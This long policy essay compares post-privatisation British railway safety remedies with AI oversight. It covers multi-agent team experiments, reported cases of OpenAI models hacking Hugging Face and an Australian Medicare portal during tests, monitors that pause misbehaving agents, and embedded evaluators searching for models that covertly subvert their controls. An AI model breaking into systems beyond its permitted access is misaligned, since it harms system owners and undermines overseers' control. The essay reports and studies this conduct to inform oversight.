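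"Diffusion of responsibility" may also be a slightly inaccurate name. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent told to write one part of a program might ignore the rest because it is following instructions, not because it expects another agent to check. That would be closer to the railway's problem with wheel and rail.

### Why a safety lead helped

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for making sure the whole program met the safety goal and was allowed to change any file, whoever had written it. Agents could mention problems in a group chat, but the chat didn't establish who had to test the finished program or who could change another agent's work. The chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but its average advantage could have been due to chance.

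The researchers also told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it saw. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task either, although each programmer now had much the same duty as the lead. The task seems to need one agent that can't assume another will do it. Having reviewers approve each part did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety.

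Adding only a lead still gave uneven results with two of the five models. Sepsis teams reliably returned to the single agent's level only when they had both a lead and a written safety specification. Unlike the lead, the specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it made them more cautious in writing their own parts. The pattern was similar when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent.

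### Agents that work for different people

All the agents in those teams had the same goals, so they resemble departments of one firm more than they resemble Railtrack and its contractors. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a situation closer to the railway's. They gave each user a separate agent, made the users share a scarce resource, and compared the result with that of a single coordinator serving everyone.

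Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings:

- **A computing budget:** researchers' agents had to share too small a budget for running jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. Without a way to talk, they managed 7%.
- **A software release:** agents competed to get corrections in before a deadline. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the possible value and the coordinator 92%.
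- **A clinic:** patients' agents had to get urgent appointments in a full diary. Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time and the coordinator 84.3%.
- **Group orders and bookings:** the coordinator met one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

In the computing task, a smaller share of agents took part as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. A lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

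The clinic results are a reason not to rely on communication as the solution. Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, because they could still share notes on each patient. They succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them on the same runs. When patients gave their details over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed some urgent cases, but in 80% of the missed cases at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Clear instructions to book a same-day visit and to act on information from relatives raised the team's success rate to 95.3% without a lead, well above the coordinator's rate. In the release task, Opus 5 agents also did about as well without a lead as with one once they knew the order of priority.

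Both experiments therefore suggest that sharing information is not enough when nobody has a clear duty to act on it. But *Worse Together* mostly measures how well agents share scarce resources, and only the clinic resembles a safety problem.

Experiments on teams of AI agents are also only indirect evidence about companies. An agent has no salary, contract or fear of prosecution, and copies of one model are likely to share blind spots that people from different firms would not. Companies can also learn from failures and change their procedures. Where businesses use such teams to run their products, the experiments are direct evidence about those products, but not about how OpenAI and an Australian agency will treat each other.

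### Why nobody can say how common these failures are

The four cases are ones that came to light, not a representative sample. A death on a public road is hard to hide, and Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. The Medicare breach might have stayed unknown if that break-in had not prompted OpenAI to look back through its records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, but only in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The number of known cases jumped that summer partly because companies started looking for them and disclosing them.

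Companies and governments also choose which part of a case to reveal. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May, the decision of 27 June and the missed connection on 17 July, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's account of who knew what. The Australian government published 18 recommendations from its review but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The detailed Medicare timeline is public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

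Such choices can badly distort a count. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 failures arise between organisations and 100 within single organisations. Failures between organisations may be more likely to become public, because two parties may know about them and either could reveal them. If half of these failures become public, but only a tenth of those within single organisations do, the public record will contain 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Failures between organisations would then make up 83% of the public record, although their true share is 50%.

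The record could instead undercount faults between companies, because neither company may see enough to recognise them, as with the tenant in Dublin who smelled gas. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the known cases without knowing both how many failures of each type stay hidden and how many tests and products ran without trouble.

The cases can still be sorted individually. Two need more than one row because, in each, one failure allowed the harm and a different one delayed the response.

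| Failure | Where it arose | Would one organisation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's fatal crash in Tempe | Within one, with weak state oversight | Probably not; Uber already controlled the software, the driver and the emergency braking |
| OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in | Within one | No; the warnings were already inside OpenAI |
| The delay in linking OpenAI's models to that break-in | Between organisations | Possibly; each company had half of the evidence |
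| The model's entry into the Medicare portal, unnoticed for weeks | Within one, helped by a separate weakness at Services Australia | No; OpenAI was not watching its own model closely enough |
| OpenAI's late and incomplete notice to Australia | Between organisations | The question hardly applies; a deadline and a proper contact would have helped |
| The nine days before the prime minister's office heard | Undetermined | It depends on whether several agencies of one government count as one organisation |
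| The Binance theft | Undetermined, but more likely within one | Probably not, if Binance controlled the tool as fully as it appears |

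## Which remedies worked on the railway?

Merging organisations would have prevented few of the AI failures, and it was only one of the remedies Britain tried on its railway. Between 2000 and 2005 Britain also took powers away from Railtrack, set up two safety bodies and made every train company fit equipment that brakes a train at a red signal. These changes overlapped with each other and with a large rise in spending. For most of them, there is better evidence that they fixed an administrative problem than that they saved lives.

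The table ranks the remedies by the strength of that evidence.

| Remedy | Problem it addressed | When | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) | Drivers passing red signals | Fitted by the end of 2003 | Strong: a type of fatal collision that had persisted for 35 years stopped |
| Replacing and grinding more rail | Track in worse condition than Railtrack knew | From late 2000 | Good: broken rails fell by about 40% in two years |
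| Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) | Reports that waited for the courts, and a regulator that might have to investigate itself | October 2005 | Good for quicker and more independent reports, slight for fewer accidents |
| In-house maintenance | An owner that couldn't judge or direct its contractors | June 2003 to July 2004 | Fair for punctuality, weak for safety |
| Approval of safety cases by the HSE | Railtrack judging its own customers | End of 2000 | Weak: it removed a conflict of interest, with no measured result |
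| Independent standards body | Railtrack controlling rules that bound other companies | April 2003 | Weak, for the same reason |
| Confidential reporting | Staff afraid to report dangers | Nationwide from 2000 | Weakest: a change in the number of reports can mean opposite things |

### Brakes that work when the driver doesn't

TPWS uses transmitters between the rails. When a signal is red, one set brakes any train that passes the signal, and another set, further back, brakes a train approaching too fast to stop. Unlike Automatic Train Protection, TPWS does not supervise a train's speed continuously, and a very fast train may still run some way past the signal. But it is much cheaper, and the railway could fit it quickly to the signals where an overrun was most likely to cause a collision.

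Rail Engineer's *Investigating accidents* traces the adoption of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) to the joint inquiry that followed Southall and Ladbroke Grove. But the government had already made regulations in August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, that required the whole industry to fit train protection by the end of 2003.

The law mattered because the equipment works only if both the train and the signal have it. If half the trains and half the signals were fitted, and any train was equally likely to approach any signal, only a quarter of approaches would be protected. With 90% of each fitted, 81% would be. A train company that paid for the equipment would therefore get little benefit until Railtrack had fitted the signals, and vice versa. Some of the benefit would also go to other companies, because its trains would be less likely to hit theirs. Thames Trains had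 already turned down the more expensive system, but the regulations took that choice away from every company at once.

The results appear in Evans's later figures, which cover 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns on the national network from 1967 to 2019. The table separates out the accidents in which a train passed a red signal into the path of another train, as at Southall and Ladbroke Grove.

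| Period | Train-kilometres (billion) | Red signal, conflicting train | All other fatal train accidents | Total per billion train-km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–76 | 4.43 | 4 | 35 | 8.8 |
| 1977–86 | 4.12 | 4 | 17 | 5.1 |
| 1987–96 | 4.28 | 5 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 1997–2001 | 2.47 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2002–06 | 2.61 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–11 | 2.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–19 | 4.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most kinds of fatal accident became steadily rarer over these decades, but these collisions didn't. They happened about once per billion train-kilometres from the 1960s to the end of the century, and then they stopped. If the 15 collisions had been scattered at random over all the train-kilometres from 1967 to 2019, the chance that every one of them would fall before 2002 is

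(15.30 / 25.31)^15, or about 1 in 1,900.

This assumes that the underlying risk would have stayed level without TPWS. If it had instead been falling by 7.4% a year, Evans's estimate for all fatal train accidents, the chance of no collisions after 2001 would be about one in three, and TPWS might have had little to do with it. But a risk falling that fast would have produced most of its collisions early on, and the chance of as many as 7 of the 15 coming after 1986, as they did, would be below 1%.

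TPWS deserves only part of the credit for the improvement in safety at red signals. Evans counts another eight fatal accidents in which a train passed a red signal and ran into one travelling the same way on the same track. All eight had happened by the end of 1986, long before anyone fitted TPWS. The railway also improved driver training and signal visibility after Ladbroke Grove, which must have prevented some overruns.

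A comparison with the rest of Europe makes TPWS the more likely explanation. According to a summary by PACTS, a British transport safety council, Evans's study of European railways from 1980 to 2019 found that safety improved generally but the mix of accident causes hardly changed. Trains passing signals at danger remained the most frequent cause of fatal collisions and derailments. In Britain, the mix changed during the years when the railway was being fitted with equipment to guard against that cause.

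The regulator, ORR (2021), also credits the rapid installation of TPWS with a dramatic reduction in the risk from signals passed at danger. The joint inquiry had also wanted the railway to fit a better system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed all the way along the line. ORR concluded that the risk remaining after TPWS was too small to make fitting ETCS reasonably practicable for safety alone, so ETCS is being introduced slowly, as old signalling wears out.

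No signalling equipment, even ETCS, can stop a train whose wheels are sliding. On 21 October 2024 a westbound train at Talerddig in mid-Wales failed to stop in a passing loop, ran on to a single line and hit an eastbound train head on at about 30 mph. One passenger died and four people were seriously hurt, according to RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025*. The *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from RSSB, the industry's standards body, notes that the line had ETCS and that the rails were slippery. The sliding led to what looks very like the kind of collision that had stopped happening.

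### Bringing maintenance back in-house

A train crashed at Potters Bar in May 2002 when the points failed because nuts had come off the bars that hold the moving rails in position. Jarvis, the contractor responsible for the points, suggested sabotage, but investigators found no evidence of it. Network Rail bought Railtrack five months later and took on its contracts and its liability for the crash. In 2011 a court fined Network Rail £3 million.

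In 2004 Iain Coucher, Network Rail's deputy chief executive, explained to the journalist Richard Hope what had gone wrong with the contracts. Railtrack had expected private contractors to cut costs by 30%, so the first contracts, signed in 1995, paid a lump sum that shrank over time. The contractors saved on labour, and their combined workforce fell from about 18,000 to about 12,000 by 1999. They then had to rebuild it after losing much of its experience.

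A second problem was that nobody had clear responsibility for the heavy repairs that keep worn track going for a few more years. The contractor would say that the track was too old to maintain and that Railtrack should renew it. Railtrack, without knowing the track's condition, would reply that it could still be maintained. Each side saved money by leaving this gap between them open.

When the contracts came up for renewal around 1999 and 2000, the contractors raised their prices and the rail regulator doubled the penalties. Railtrack thought it couldn't afford many of the new prices, and it often agreed to pay a contractor's costs plus a margin and to carry the risk of penalties itself. Coucher says that performance declined in the summer of 2000 because the contractors no longer had an incentive to maintain the track.

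Alistair Darling, the transport secretary, told MPs that the previous Conservative government was to blame for imposing cost-plus contracts at privatisation (Hansard, 2003). Coucher's much more detailed account corrects this. According to Coucher, privatisation produced fixed-price contracts that were too cheap, and Railtrack introduced the cost-plus ones later.

Network Rail took over maintenance in the Reading area in June 2003 as a trial. That October, Network Rail (2003) announced that it would take back all 20 contract areas from the seven contractors. It expected about 18,500 people to transfer, but put the total at about 16,000 when the last group moved in July 2004. Hardly anyone refused to go. At Jarvis, all but 14 of 3,250 people transferred. Network Rail could therefore regain the expertise that had moved to the contractors with the work.

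#### What the delay figures show

Reading had the most impressive result. Over the 24 weeks to the end of March 2004, delay minutes there fell 38% compared with the year before, against 19% to 21% in the rest of the organisation. Coucher said that not all of the difference was due to in-house maintenance.

Four months later, Network Rail's *Delays tumble as maintenance and operations are unified after almost 10 years* (2004) claimed that delays had fallen by an average of 21% in the areas where maintenance had been in-house for some time. The periods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 21% is no better than what the rest of the network, most of which contractors still maintained, had achieved up to March. Reading may have been an unusually good case, or have had more room to improve.

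East Anglia complicates the case for the policy. A contractor still did the work there, under a newer type of contract that let Network Rail make the main decisions. Coucher called the area's performance outstanding and reported a real recovery in the condition of its track and equipment. He told Hope that there was nothing wrong with outsourcing maintenance, provided that the client specifies the work more closely and makes more of the decisions. Network Rail might therefore have got much of the policy's benefit by becoming an informed buyer.

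Nobody can now find out whether in-house work or private contracting was better, because Network Rail ended the comparison. Tim Collins, for the Opposition, complained that it had taken a few areas in-house to compare them with contractors, then decided within months to take over every area. His complaint was fair, because leaving ten areas with contractors for five years under East Anglia's terms would have provided proper evidence.

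#### What it cost

Saving money was at least as important a motive as safety. Darling told MPs that more efficient working would contribute to savings of up to £300 million a year within three years. Network Rail's figure in July 2004 was around £700 million over five years, an average of £140 million a year. Network Rail had room to cut costs. Darling said it had found differences of up to 60% in the cost of the same work in similar parts of the country.

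Maintenance cost £1.32 billion in 2003–04, 50% more in real terms than in 1995–96. The target for 2008–09 was £0.9 billion. If Network Rail met it, maintenance would cost about as much as it had in the first year of the contracts.

Network Rail kept using contractors for renewals, which are larger jobs such as replacing a length of track, because it thought there was a competitive market of specialists. When Darling announced the change to MPs, he also told them about new track at Cheadle Hulme that Jarvis appeared not to have finished properly. That was renewal work, so the change would not have prevented the problem.

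#### Whether the track became safer

The number of broken rails is the best measure available, and it doesn't support the case for in-house maintenance. It fell sharply after Hatfield, before Network Rail took over and while contractors still did all the work. Railtrack probably improved the track more in those two years by replacing and grinding rails than any change of employer could have, although it did so only after a fatal crash and at great expense.

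The track continued to improve under Network Rail, and by 2021 the risk from track was the lowest it had been, according to ORR. In-house maintenance may well have helped, but Evans's count of fatal accidents includes too few caused by bad track to show this. The three were Hatfield and Potters Bar, under the contractors, and Grayrigg, after they had gone.

### Grayrigg, where there was no contractor to blame

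On 23 February 2007, a Virgin express from London to Glasgow derailed at 95 mph on a set of points near Grayrigg in Cumbria. All nine vehicles left the rails and eight went down an embankment. One passenger died, and 30 people were seriously injured. Network Rail owned the points, set the standards for maintaining them and employed the people who inspected them.

RAIB's *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008) found three causes and concluded that the crash needed all of them:

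1. **A joint came undone.** The two moving rails in a set of points are held apart by metal stretcher bars. The bolts fixing one of these bars to a rail unwound.
2. **The points were badly adjusted.** A gap that should have been 1.5 mm was about 8 mm. Once the joint had failed, this let the other moving rail shift to where passing wheels could strike it, and the repeated blows broke or loosened the remaining bars.
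3. **Nobody inspected them.** A supervisor had agreed to add the weekly visual inspection to another job he was doing on Sunday 18 February. By the time Sunday came he had forgotten, and he stopped short of the points.

There had been warnings, as at Hatfield. On 7 January staff found the bolts of that same joint completely unwound. They fitted new ones, but the bar failed again within about five weeks. Data from a measuring train on 12 February showed that wheels were probably hitting the rail. Images from another on 21 February, two days before the crash, showed that the joints of a second bar were missing. The company that owned the points had all this evidence but still let trains run over them at full speed.

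RAIB also made a familiar wider criticism, that Network Rail had about 13,500 sets of moving rails of this design in use but no systematic way of tracking how their components performed or whether its inspections suited them. Its maintenance records didn't show how often staff had tightened the bolts. It had therefore judged the risk to be low. Stretcher bars had also come loose at Potters Bar, less than five years earlier.

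Some of this may be a legacy of the contracting years, since the workforce had been back in-house for less than three years and the design was decades old. One crash can't show that in-house maintenance is as dangerous as contracting, but Grayrigg does show that employing the workforce isn't enough to make a track owner understand its track. Somebody still has to collect the findings from inspections and measuring trains, and be responsible for acting on them.

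### Investigators who don't regulate or prosecute

Before 2005 the HSE regulated safety on the railway, investigated serious accidents and could prosecute the companies involved. Lord Cullen wanted to separate regulation from investigation. A regulator that investigates a crash may have to judge its own inspections and approvals, and the public has reason to doubt its findings even if the investigators are honest. The power to prosecute also gives witnesses who might end up in court good reason to say little.

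Parliament created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) in 2003, and it began work on 17 October 2005. According to its *Annual Report 2005*, the branch does not assign blame or liability, it keeps witness statements confidential, and its chief inspector reports directly to the transport secretary. It can investigate near misses as well as accidents. In its first eleven weeks it received 100 notifications and opened 17 investigations. A European directive of 2004 also required every member state to have an independent investigator, so Britain would have needed a similar body even without Lord Cullen's recommendation.

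Grayrigg was a good test of the new arrangement. RAIB published its immediate findings three days after the crash and its full report after 20 months, while the final report on Hatfield had taken almost six years. In 2012, more than three years after RAIB had published the cause, a court fined Network Rail £4 million over the crash. RAIB's report also has a chapter on the safety regulator and an appendix on how the inspectorate had responded to the recommendations from Potters Bar. Cullen had wanted an independent body to be able to do this.

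RAIB can't make anyone follow its recommendations. The regulator, ORR, has to ensure that companies consider them, and it can use its own powers to enforce a change. ORR took over railway safety from the HSE in 2006, and after Grayrigg it served Network Rail with a formal notice to improve how it planned and monitored visual inspections. It served a second notice, about the joint that had failed, in response to urgent advice from RAIB. The second notice was under appeal when RAIB's report came out, so even a clear finding did not immediately settle what the company had to do.

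According to the Department for Transport, RAIB had sent people to 752 accidents and incidents by the end of 2024 and published 419 full reports, which add a great deal to public knowledge of how railways go wrong. It is much harder to say whether this work has prevented accidents, because fatal train accidents were already so rare in 2005 that even a large effect on them would be almost impossible to detect.

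### Taking the rule book away from Railtrack

At first, Railtrack approved the train companies' safety cases, and one of its directorates wrote the standards that everyone on the network had to follow. Both powers created conflicts of interest. A strict standard for trains might save Railtrack money on track, and a train company that disliked a decision had to argue with the company whose track it used.

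The government dealt with safety cases first. From the end of 2000, train companies submitted them directly to the HSE. Railtrack moved its standards work into a subsidiary called Railway Safety at about the same time.

Cullen thought the subsidiary, Railway Safety, was an unsatisfactory compromise. It had some distance from the managers who ran the network, but Railtrack still owned it, so it could neither speak for Railtrack nor convince the other companies that it was independent. He recommended an independent body instead. Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded* reports that the government immediately accepted all 74 recommendations in his second report.

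After Railtrack's collapse, an MP asked whether Cullen would revise his recommendations to allow for a not-for-profit owner, and the government said no (Hansard, 2001). The new body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (now RSSB), opened in April 2003. By then the shareholders whose interests had worried people were gone, but a not-for-profit track owner could also want rules that suited its budget.

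Some critics thought independence from Railtrack was not enough. The Irish Times' *New rail bodies needed to put safety back on track* quotes Louise Christian, a solicitor for bereaved families, who feared that the new body would be "just the same people sitting in a different place". Her fear had some basis, since the industry's companies are RSSB's members. Tony Jasper, who survived the Ladbroke Grove crash, wanted one organisation to take overall responsibility for safety.

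Britain never quite created a single safety authority. RSSB manages the standards, ORR enforces the law, RAIB investigates, and each company remains responsible for its own operations. TPWS suggests that the railway could manage without a single authority as long as somebody could bind every company when it mattered. The government did this for train protection through regulations. A standards body that needed its members to agree might have taken much longer.

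The effect of the two changes cannot be measured well, because they applied to the whole industry and left no companies under the old rules for comparison. The case for them rests on the conflict of interest, which would have justified a change even if it had never led to an accident. On the main line, the new form of the safety case regime lasted only until 2006, when safety certificates and authorisations replaced it. A company must still satisfy the regulator about how it manages safety before it can run trains.

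### Confidential reporting

A track worker who reports a danger may annoy a supervisor, and a contractor's employee may also worry about the next contract. The Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS) lets staff report concerns to an outside body, which passes them to the company without naming the person. It began in Scotland in 1996, and after Ladbroke Grove the government had it extended to the whole national railway.

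The number of reports can't show whether CIRAS works, because a rise might mean more dangers or more trust.

Confidential reporting through CIRAS would have done little at Hatfield or Ladbroke Grove, because warnings about the rail and the signal had already reached people who could have acted. It is useful for hazards that managers would otherwise never hear about, such as exhausted workers on double shifts, but these hazards are hard to count.

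### How much would have improved anyway

The remedies coincided with a period, from 2008 to 2019, with no fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns. Evans estimates that the accident rate fell by 7.4% a year over the whole 53 years, with a standard error of 0.9%, so a good part of the improvement would have come without any new institutions.

But the railway seems to have become safer than British Rail's record would have predicted. British Rail's rate of fatal train accidents had been falling by about 5% a year. A rough extension of that trend to the traffic of 2004 to 2019 gives about 11 fatal accidents, and there was one, at Grayrigg. Even if the expected number were half that, the chance of one or none would be only about 3%. TPWS can explain only part of the improvement, because collisions at red signals were a minority of the accidents.

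Increased spending is an obvious candidate for a remedy that worked. The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) lists about £2.2 billion of public support for the railway in 2002–03, and the Opposition told Parliament that the industry would soon take more than £5 billion a year. The rail regulator allowed Network Rail to spend £22.2 billion on its existing infrastructure over the five years to 2009. At the end of that period, spending was still due to be 30% higher than before Hatfield.

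A lot of that money paid for work that earlier owners had put off. British Rail had estimated that it needed to replace about 800 km of track a year to keep the network's condition steady. By Darling's figures, replacement had dropped to about 300 miles (480 km) a year just before privatisation and about 200 miles (320 km) after it. Raising replacement from less than half of what is needed to most of it should make a railway safer, regardless of who employs the track workers.

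Better trains helped as well. RAIB thought the train's laminated windows, strong couplers and tough bodies had kept casualties down at Grayrigg. Evans finds no clear trend in deaths per fatal accident, but stronger trains may also prevent deaths altogether in some accidents, which his count then excludes. ORR gives a broader list of reasons for good safety results, including investment, leadership, innovation and collaboration across interfaces. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed, and probably nobody could.

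The good run ended at Carmont in Aberdeenshire in August 2020, when a train hit debris that heavy rain had washed on to the line, and three people died. RAIB found that Carillion, a contractor, had not built a trackside drain to its design, and that Network Rail hadn't noticed. As at Potters Bar eighteen years earlier, the track's owner had accepted work without knowing whether it had been done properly. Construction work like this had stayed with contractors after 2004.

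### Great British Railways

The government now wants a much bigger change than the creation of Network Rail. The Railways Bill would put the track and most passenger trains under Great British Railways (GBR), which the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill* describes as a "directing mind" that would eliminate the network's fragmentation. The Bill went to the House of Commons on 5 November 2025 and reached the House of Lords on 11 June 2026.

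The Railways Bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. UK Parliament's *Railways Bill* lists the Lords version of 26 October as the latest text, and the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment* (2026) shows that ministers were still changing it on 9 November. Railway PRO's *Profound changes through the UK Railways Act*, a trade-press article whose title already calls the Bill an Act, forecasts that GBR will start about a year after the Bill becomes law and by the end of 2027. That timetable is possible only if the Lords finish with the Bill soon.

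Ownership has changed faster, because an earlier law was enough to allow it. South Western Railway became publicly owned in May 2025, and by February 2026, when West Midlands Trains followed, more than half of the operators due to transfer had done so.

*Third reading of the Railways Bill*, a government speech, argues for these changes mainly on the grounds that the privatised system was "corroding in a state of perpetual decline" and that passengers deserve a more reliable one, rather than on safety. The safety record weighs against the changes, since the divided railway became one of the safest in Europe.

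GBR could still help with the kind of problem Kemp described at Hatfield. For the first time since 1994, one organisation would bear the cost of the wear that trains and rails cause each other, so it would have a reason to look for the cheapest and safest combination. ORR also sees opportunities for better co-ordination between infrastructure managers and train operators. However, leasing companies would still own most of the trains and freight would stay private, so some interfaces would remain.

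A merged railway would also have fewer outsiders with a reason to complain. Under GBR, a letter like the one Railtrack received about the signal at Ladbroke Grove would be an internal memo, and whether anyone outside heard about it would depend on ORR, RAIB and the confidential reporting system.

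## Can the railway remedies work for AI?

AI has a rough counterpart to every remedy Britain tried on its railway, but few of these counterparts have the force of law. TPWS, the railway remedy with the best record, reached every train because regulations set a deadline for installing it.

| Railway remedy | Nearest AI counterpart | Power it has now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPWS | Automatic monitors that flag or pause a misbehaving AI agent | Each developer decides where to use them | A rule that covers every developer |
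| Replacing and grinding more rail | Spending on security and alignment, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay | Each company sets its own budget | A public count, like broken rails, to show whether it is enough |
| Independent accident investigation | Reviews by invited evaluators | Only what the developer agrees to | A right to demand evidence |
| In-house maintenance | Deployers with their own testers | Whatever their contracts allow | Enough information from suppliers |
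| Approval of safety cases by the HSE | The EU's AI Office, and the regulator that three American bills propose | The EU can order changes; the bills are not law | A general duty to get approval before release |
| Independent standards body | European standards bodies and the AI Evaluator Forum | Mostly voluntary | Agreed tests of whether a model is safe |
| Confidential reporting | California's protection for whistleblowers | Covers some staff at the largest developers | An outside body that passes on concerns without names |

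TPWS also had an advantage that no law can give to an AI safeguard. It dealt with one well-understood fault, trains passing red signals, and it worked whatever the driver was thinking. A rule requiring monitors to cover every internal test would have closed a gap before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's monitor helps only if a model's written reasoning shows what the model is doing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

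Until recently, developers largely controlled what outside testers could publish. In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Results from unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential, so a tester might have had no right to tell readers that OpenAI had removed something.

The Hugging Face break-in strengthened the case for deeper access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving resident evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised similar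 access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, which studies how models behave, and Goodfire, which analyses their internal workings. The terms differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
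|---|---|---|
| Access | Described as employee-like, though METR's first assessment did not have unrestricted access | Selected models, records and staff, agreed separately with each assessor |
| Scope | METR's own assessments of risk, starting with how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | A set question for each assessor, such as whether models covertly work against their developer |
| Length | Ongoing; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
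| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information, and METR can say that it did | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
| Delay | METR published its first assessment a week after finishing on site | OpenAI can ask assessors to hold a report back |

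Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that OpenAI approves which of its staff take part and decides on any request to see more. In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce sends its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and takes no payment.

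According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo Research staff will look for models trying to subvert their own or their successors' controls, during training and internal use as well as in tests. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

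These terms could discourage the kind of warning that confidential reporting on the railway was meant to encourage. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer who is not on the list would therefore come to OpenAI's attention before being able to discuss the concern with Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also told NPR that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

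Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's part is more independent. It will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. A narrow question can still be worth asking, but an assessor limited to one training run won't find a problem in another, and the missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in were spread across several teams.

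### What METR's access achieved

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Most of that period came before the October announcement, so this was an early version of the arrangement.

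METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, and METR was 95% confident that the true figure was between 1.5 and 2.8. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

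Anthropic's policy sets an early warning about AI-driven research at roughly a twofold speed-up. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

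The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the judgement was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have worked that out from the public version. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It gave expected future models and its overall rate of progress as the reason, so it is unclear whether METR's review prompted the decision.

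In May, METR (2026) had also found fault with Anthropic's previous risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public report in response. METR knew enough about such surveys to see what was wrong with this one, so it could do a kind of useful checking that Railtrack's auditors could not have done.

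Independent assessment also has clear limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

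Anthropic may have a good reason for withholding the evidence, since publishing it could make the race faster if it shows how to speed up AI research. If so, competition is limiting what the public can learn about safety, even though nobody has shortened a test. Britain's rail accident investigators also keep some evidence confidential, but they have a legal right to collect it and don't need a railway company's permission to publish. An AI regulator could receive the unredacted report and have the power to act on it. Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI, will instead send its full findings to a committee within OpenAI.

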